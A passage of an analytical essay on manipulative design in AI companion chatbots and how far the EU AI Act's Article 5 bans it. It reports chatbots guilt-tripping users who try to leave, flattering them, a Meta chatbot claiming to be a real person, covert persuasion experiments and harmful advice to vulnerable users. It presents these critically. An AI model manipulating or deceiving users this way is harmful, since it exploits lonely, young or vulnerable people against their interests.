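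AI companions also seem to help some people. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. Feeling heard accounted for much of the effect. Maples and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, and 3% said it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. The survey relied on users' own reports and had no comparison group, but even that small share would matter if the reports are accurate.

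A companion chatbot can both benefit and manipulate its users. If it makes lonely people feel heard, they have a good reason to return, but the same feeling makes "please don't leave" harder to ignore. The practical comparison is between a companion that uses these tactics and one that doesn't, and the example of Flourish suggests that users can get the benefits without the manipulation. In *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, Tappin asks of every claim of harm or benefit, "Compared to what?" Someone who gets flattering advice from a chatbot might otherwise have asked a blunt friend, an equally flattering one, or nobody. The experiments on sycophancy compare two kinds of chatbot, so they are much more informative about how a company should design its product than about whether people would be better off without it.

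Google and the companion company Character.AI settled a lawsuit by a Florida mother whose 14-year-old son had died by suicide after conversations with one of its chatbots. The settlement did not decide whether the chatbot caused his death. Techdirt's *Before We Blame AI For Suicide* warns against looking for a single culprit, as people earlier did with cyberbullying and social media, when researchers understand so little about why people take their own lives. That is a sound objection to claims that a chatbot caused a death, but a weaker one to judging the design. A company can be at fault for letting its product encourage a suicidal person, or for failing to direct that person to help, even if nobody can establish what would have happened otherwise.

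### Influence that users can see

*Simulated Affection, Engineered Trust* (2025) accepts that users typically understand that a companion chatbot is software, but adds that many form social ties with it anyway. Jarovsky uses a definition from Susser and colleagues that requires manipulation to be covert, and under that definition it is not obvious that these users are being manipulated. Marshini Chetty, whose experiments on consent showed that dark patterns worked even on users who had been warned about them, likewise describes manipulation as hidden influence in a UChicago News podcast.

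CDT disagrees. "Dark patterns do not operate only where users are unaware of the manipulation," it argues in a passage that 404 Media quotes. Its reason is that designs can build on reciprocity, rapport and the tendency to see human traits in objects. These tendencies persist even when people know about them, much as an optical illusion persists when people know how it works.

Specifying what users are supposed to know resolves part of the disagreement. A man can be certain that his companion is a program without knowing that the company keeps whichever style of farewell keeps people talking longest. Susser and colleagues are concerned with awareness of the influence, which a label reading "you are talking to an AI" does not reveal. Some users lack even the basic knowledge. Kitson (2026), in *Chatbots blurring lines between humans and software, researchers warn*, reports interviews with parents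 who say their children are convinced that there is a person inside the phone or computer. The MIT psychologist Sherry Turkle, who criticises chatbots' "pretend empathy", says AI is interfering with the way children learn to tell people from objects. The parents' reports can't show how many children think this way, but those who do are completely deceived.

Adults also find this influence hard to recognise. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi and colleagues (2025) asked 34 people to compare manipulative chatbot replies with neutral ones. Participants often noticed exaggerated agreement, slanted framing or intrusive questions, but they sometimes accepted the same behaviour as ordinary help. The study is too small to estimate how often people miss manipulation. The comparison probably also made manipulation easier to spot than it is in real life, where people don't see a neutral alternative.

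The farewell tactics remain a problem for the definition of manipulation as hidden influence, because a plea not to leave is openly visible. People in the experiments felt manipulated, and some stayed because they were angry. A defender of the definition can consistently call this pressure rather than manipulation, but that would exclude one of the best-documented examples of what Jarovsky's critique of companions seems to be about.

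Open persuasion can also change opinions more than hidden influence does. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla ran an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21.

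This is strong evidence against the fear that a chatbot can greatly change people's political views without their noticing. It does not isolate the effect of secrecy, because the open conversation also focused on one subject, while the covert chatbot argued its case only when the topic came up. The study also did not measure disclosure, loneliness or time spent, the outcomes most relevant to companion chatbots. The 21 points are not evidence of manipulation, because a chatbot that states its aim and gives honest reasons is persuading people in the usual sense.

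Covertness alone therefore seems to be a poor test of manipulation. Sunstein's definition, which depends on whether an influence engages people's capacity for reflection, works better here. The open argument about economic policy can pass that test, while the plea not to leave fails it whether or not the user sees through it. But the definition is too broad, because a friend's comforting words also bypass reflection and people don't usually call them manipulative.

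Jarovsky's other two conditions, harm to the user and a benefit to the provider, help to narrow it. Michal Luria, who co-wrote the CDT report, uses only the second when she tells Tech Policy Press that a chatbot's dark patterns can be any interaction that steers users in a direction that "prioritizes company interest". An honest recommendation of a paid plan could meet that description, even if the plan suited the user well. Under both of Jarovsky's conditions, a companion that comforts someone and then lets them leave would not qualify, but one that uses the comfort to extract a secret would, even if the user never forgets that it is a machine.

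## How far the EU AI Act bans manipulative design

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. Article 5 bans a short list of AI practices outright, and manipulation comes first on it. The ban, in Article 5(1)(a), applies to any AI system, including a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT as well as a companion app. It has four conditions:

1. A company places the system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
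2. The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. They do this by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, so that people take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
4. This causes significant harm to those people or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

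All four conditions must be met, with a plausible causal link from the technique to the behaviour and from the behaviour to the harm. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. A company that breaks it risks the Act's heaviest fine, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The Act leaves most of these terms undefined. The main guidance on them is *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, which came out two days after the ban took effect. According to *Prohibited practices*, a web page by Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, the guidelines are non-binding and each case needs its own assessment. The EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the terms mean.

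To test the ban, suppose a companion app uses guilt-inducing tactics like those De Freitas's team found, and answers every goodbye by telling users that it will be lonely without them and asking whether they still care. The app clearly meets the first condition because the company offers it to people in the EU, but the other three conditions are harder to assess.

### The technique

The app's plea is not subliminal, because users read every word of it. The European Commission's examples of subliminal techniques include images that flash past too quickly to notice and sounds hidden under other sounds.

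It could still be purposefully manipulative. The Commission applies this term to techniques that are designed, or "objectively aim", to undermine people's free choice, typically by exploiting cognitive biases or psychological vulnerabilities. Following a recital in the Act, the Commission also includes cases where people notice the influence but cannot control or resist it. This makes the ban wider than the definition of manipulation that Jarovsky borrows, which covers only hidden influence.

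On the European Commission's reading, an AI system can manipulate people "purposefully" even if no human intended the manipulation and the company meant no harm. A chatbot may learn to manipulate from its training data, or because people rated manipulative replies highly during training. The exception is manipulation that is "merely incidental", provided the company has taken appropriate precautions against any significant harm that is reasonably likely. So the app's developers could not escape the ban just by showing that nobody wrote the plea. They would have to show that they had looked for such behaviour and tried to prevent it, which is difficult for a company that trains its chatbot to prolong conversations.

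A court might give "purposefully" more weight than the Commission does. The Commission says authorities should interpret the prohibitions narrowly because the fines are high, but it does not read this word narrowly.

The plea may also be deceptive. The guidelines define deceptive techniques as presenting false or misleading information with the objective or effect of deceiving people. The company has no basis for telling users that the companion will suffer when they leave. Some users will believe it, but others will treat it as part of a story they have chosen to join and will not be deceived.

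### The decision to stay

The third condition doesn't require intent either, because the Act covers effects as well as objectives. Under the European Commission's approach, which it borrows from EU consumer law, an authority has to prove only that the technique is likely to change people's behaviour, not that it did. The authority usually considers the effect on the average member of the group the system affects. The Commission cites *Compass Banca* on this point, which makes this average person fairly similar to Jarovsky's Homo manipulable. If the manipulation is highly personalised, the authority can instead consider its effect on a particular individual, which is important for an AI companion that records what made someone stay last time.

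The farewell experiments are useful evidence on this condition because people who had already said goodbye stayed longer. But an "appreciable" impairment has to be substantial, and some participants stayed because they were angry. Someone who argues with a chatbot for ten minutes has let it provoke them but may still fully understand what is happening. A user who tries to leave every night and rarely manages it has a much stronger case for appreciable impairment.

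The company's own records could settle whether the farewell distorted users' behavior. If the company tested several farewells on its users and chose the one that kept them longest, it would have measured the distortion itself. The Act exempts research and development before a product's release, but not testing in real-world conditions.

### Significant harm

Most manipulative designs escape the ban because they don't meet the fourth condition, significant harm. The European Commission treats the dark patterns prohibited by the Digital Services Act as examples of manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only "when they are likely to cause significant harms". These harms are mainly physical, psychological, financial and economic. To decide whether harm is significant, an authority considers its severity, scale, duration and reversibility, and how vulnerable the affected people are. The Commission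 accepts that psychological harm can build up over time without being immediately apparent, and that short-lived effects may matter if they occur often, so several hundred guilt trips might meet the condition even though one would not.

The guidelines give one example of a prohibited companion app and one of a lawful one. The prohibited app uses human-like features and emotional cues to make users dependent, encourages addiction-like behaviour and may lead to suicidal behaviour or harm to others. The lawful app also uses a human-like design to make people more engaged, but without other manipulative practices that are likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependency. These examples settle the extreme cases, but our app falls somewhere between them. It clearly does more than appear human, but nobody has shown that its farewells make people ill.

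It is also hard to prove that an app caused the harm. The company must have been able to foresee the harm, and it is not responsible for depression caused by events in the user's life that it doesn't know about. Lonely people are more likely to download a companion app. If one of them sleeps badly and sees fewer friends after six months, an authority has to separate the effect of the app from that of the loneliness. The farewell experiments are little help here because they measured what happened within a conversation.

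For most adult users, the app probably meets the second condition, arguably meets the third and fails the fourth. That would change if the company learned from complaints or usage data that its farewells were keeping suicidal or severely dependent people online and did nothing. The result also depends on whether an authority assesses likelihood for each user or across all users. An app with several million users may be reasonably likely to harm somebody seriously even if the risk to any one of them is tiny. The guidelines make the number of people affected relevant to whether harm is significant, but do not settle how to assess likelihood.

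### Children and lonely adults

Article 5(1)(b) also bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Like the first ban, it requires a material distortion of behaviour and significant harm, but it doesn't require proof that the system appreciably impaired anyone's ability to make an informed decision. The European Commission recommends a precautionary approach to children. One of its examples is a human-like system that simulates emotions with children in a way that fosters unhealthy attachment and manipulates how long they use it. If our app used its farewells to exploit the immaturity of 14-year-olds, the case against it would be much stronger.

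The second ban doesn't cover adults whose only vulnerability is loneliness. The Commission excludes loneliness because anyone can experience it and it is not a socio-economic condition, although exploiting it may still breach the first ban. *Ethical and Legal complexities of regulating companion chatbots* describes a deeper problem of "emergent vulnerabilities". Someone who belongs to no protected group when they install a companion chatbot may become vulnerable through months of talking to it. A fixed list of vulnerable groups can't easily cover people who become vulnerable by using the product.

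### What Jarovsky's argument implies

Jarovsky's 2022 paper came out before the EU adopted the Act, so any conclusion about Article 5 drawn from it is an inference from her general argument, not her own reading of the ban.

Jarovsky's position on intent is close to that of the guidelines. The Commission considers a technique's objective aim or effect, and this approach fits her idea of objective responsibility better than the definition of manipulation she borrows does.

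Jarovsky counts any extra data sharing as a detriment, whereas Article 5 requires significant harm. Susan could click "accept all" on an AI-generated cookie banner every day without coming close to that threshold. The guidelines do not include loss of privacy among the main kinds of harm. Their closest example is a game that reads brain activity and secretly draws out bank details or intimate information, and even that must be capable of causing significant harm. A companion that coaxes a secret out of a user would be a privacy dark pattern in Jarovsky's sense, but it would breach Article 5 only if something worse was likely to follow, such as blackmail or serious distress. Her complaint that the law gives too little protection at the moment of data collection would therefore still largely apply under the AI Act.

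The Act is broader than her definition in one respect, because it does not require the provider to benefit. A chatbot that talks people into dangerous exercise could breach the Act even if the company gained nothing.

The European Commission and Jarovsky may also disagree about manipulation for people's own good. The Commission would allow a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, because the long-term benefit outweighs the temporary discomfort. That chatbot is not a dark pattern under her 2022 definition either. But a subliminal technique that users don't know about would fail the conditions she set in 2018 for protecting people from their own biases.

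### Is the threshold too high?

Krook (2025) accepts in *Manipulation and the AI Act* that the Act covers harm that accumulates, but doubts that it will prevent harm from long, manipulative conversations. A chatbot can reinforce someone's low mood over weeks, months or years through exchanges that each seem insignificant. Krook is mainly concerned with chatbots that offer therapy. One gave weight-loss advice to a user with an eating disorder, which could have made the illness worse.

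The guidelines tell authorities to consider cumulative effects, so the problem here is more with proof than with wording. An authority still has to identify a decision that the user would not otherwise have made, and there may be no such decision when someone's mood sinks over a year. The Commission eases this slightly by including changes in behaviour, but somebody would still have to go through thousands of messages to show that the chatbot, and not the illness, was the cause.

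A 2026 report by SciencesPo DIGILAW Clinique, a French university law clinic, and BEUC, the European consumer organisation, concludes that the ban gives users of AI companions limited protection. In the clinic's tests, Replika had strong guardrails but fostered dependency, Character AI allowed deception and sexualised content without protections, and Snapchat's My AI restricted some features for young people but still raised concerns. The report criticises the Act for defining manipulative practices poorly and for requiring significant harm, a threshold that often excludes psychological harm. It recommends amending the Act to recognise psychological damage from dependency and emotional manipulation without requiring physical harm, and imposing stricter duties on the most immersive companions.

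The criticism about psychological harm goes too far if aimed at the law as the Commission reads it, because the guidelines treat psychological harm as a separate category. The worry is still reasonable in practice, because the guidelines' example of a prohibited companion mentions suicidal behaviour and danger to others, and a cautious authority might hesitate to act against dependency alone. The proposed amendment would remove that doubt, although authorities would still have to decide when an attachment becomes harmful.

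There is also a good case for a high threshold. A company may not offer a banned system at all, and without the harm condition the ban would affect much ordinary design. Advertising appeals to emotion, and security trainers send staff fake phishing emails, which are useful because they deceive. The European Commission keeps both outside the ban unless they are likely to do serious harm. It also distinguishes manipulation from persuasion, which may appeal to emotion but gives people accurate information and leaves them able to evaluate it. AI companions relieve some people's loneliness, and a company facing a fine of 7% of turnover might remove the warmth that makes them helpful along with the pleading.

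Less harmful manipulation may still be unlawful, because EU consumer law has no threshold of significant harm, and the GDPR and the Digital Services Act continue to apply. On this view, Article 5 is a last resort for the worst products, and other laws handle the rest. That seems the best justification for the high threshold, but it depends on those laws working. In its report, the clinic doubts that they do, because it finds the GDPR hard to enforce against companions and the consumer directive outdated.

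### Telling users that they are talking to an AI

Article 50 of the Act requires companies to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless that is already obvious. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026, and the law firm Goodwin stresses in its client alert *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) that the changes to the Act that summer did not postpone it. A Meta chatbot assured Thongbue Wongbandue that it was real, and a clear label could help someone in his position.

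It would do much less about the guilt-inducing farewell, because most users of a companion app already know they are talking to software. Tech Policy Press' *Why simple bot transparency won't protect users from AI companion* also argues that disclosure is not enough, pointing to emotional dependency, harmful advice and sexual harassment by companions. Krook adds that labels may even deepen people's trust in a system, but the experiment Krook cites shows only that labels don't work on everyone, since some people still took a chatbot for a human after being told otherwise.

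The European Commission regards disclosure as reducing the risk of deception, but accepts that a labelled chatbot can still breach Article 5 if it meets all the conditions. For persuasion to be lawful, the Commission also expects more than Article 50 requires, including an explanation of what the system is trying to achieve. A notice saying "This companion is designed to keep you talking" would tell users something they may not know. But CDT's point about reciprocity suggests that knowing why a character is pleading with them may not make it much easier to leave.

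### Enforcement and the next law

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through a regulation known as the AI Omnibus. According to Goodwin, it postponed the duties for high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It did not suspend the ban on manipulation. The European Commission's *AI Act* page now lists nine prohibited practices. The newest ban, which takes effect in December 2026, covers AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material.

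The delay probably matters little for a text-based companion app. The Act treats emotion recognition systems as high-risk, but it defines them by their use of biometric data, such as a voice or a face. An app that infers sadness only from typed messages is therefore not high-risk on that ground.

National market surveillance authorities enforce Article 5, and anyone who believes a company has broken it can complain to them. ALIA, Luxembourg's media regulator, includes certain AI companions among its examples of prohibited practices. This is general guidance, not a finding against a particular app.

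Action against chatbot operators has instead focused on data protection, according to SciencesPo DIGILAW Clinique and BEUC. In May 2025 Italy's data protection authority announced a €5 million fine against Luka, the company behind Replika, for failing to identify a legal basis for its data processing, an inadequate privacy policy and weak age checks. The authority did not have to show that Replika had manipulated anyone. It is far easier to prove that a company lacked a legal basis than that a chatbot's plea caused a user's breakdown, so the GDPR may remain the more practical tool even where manipulation is the main concern.

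The proposed Digital Fairness Act could change that. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the Commission's proposal of 11 November 2026 would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state, and add nearly twenty fairly specific obligations on digital fairness. Two days earlier, Euronews' *EU to blacklist ten online design 'traps', leaked draft shows* (2026) had reported on a draft that blacklisted manipulative designs.

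The proposal covers both dark patterns and addictive design, so it may fit the guilt-inducing farewell better than Article 5 does. It is less clear how much it would protect adults. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will*, a report for the German site netzpolitik.org, notes that some of the restrictions would apply only to minors. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome significant advances but find that parts of the text need to be clarified or substantively improved. They leave open whether the proposal would protect consumers well from problems with AI agents. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have not yet taken positions on the proposal, and the existing directive applies in the meantime.
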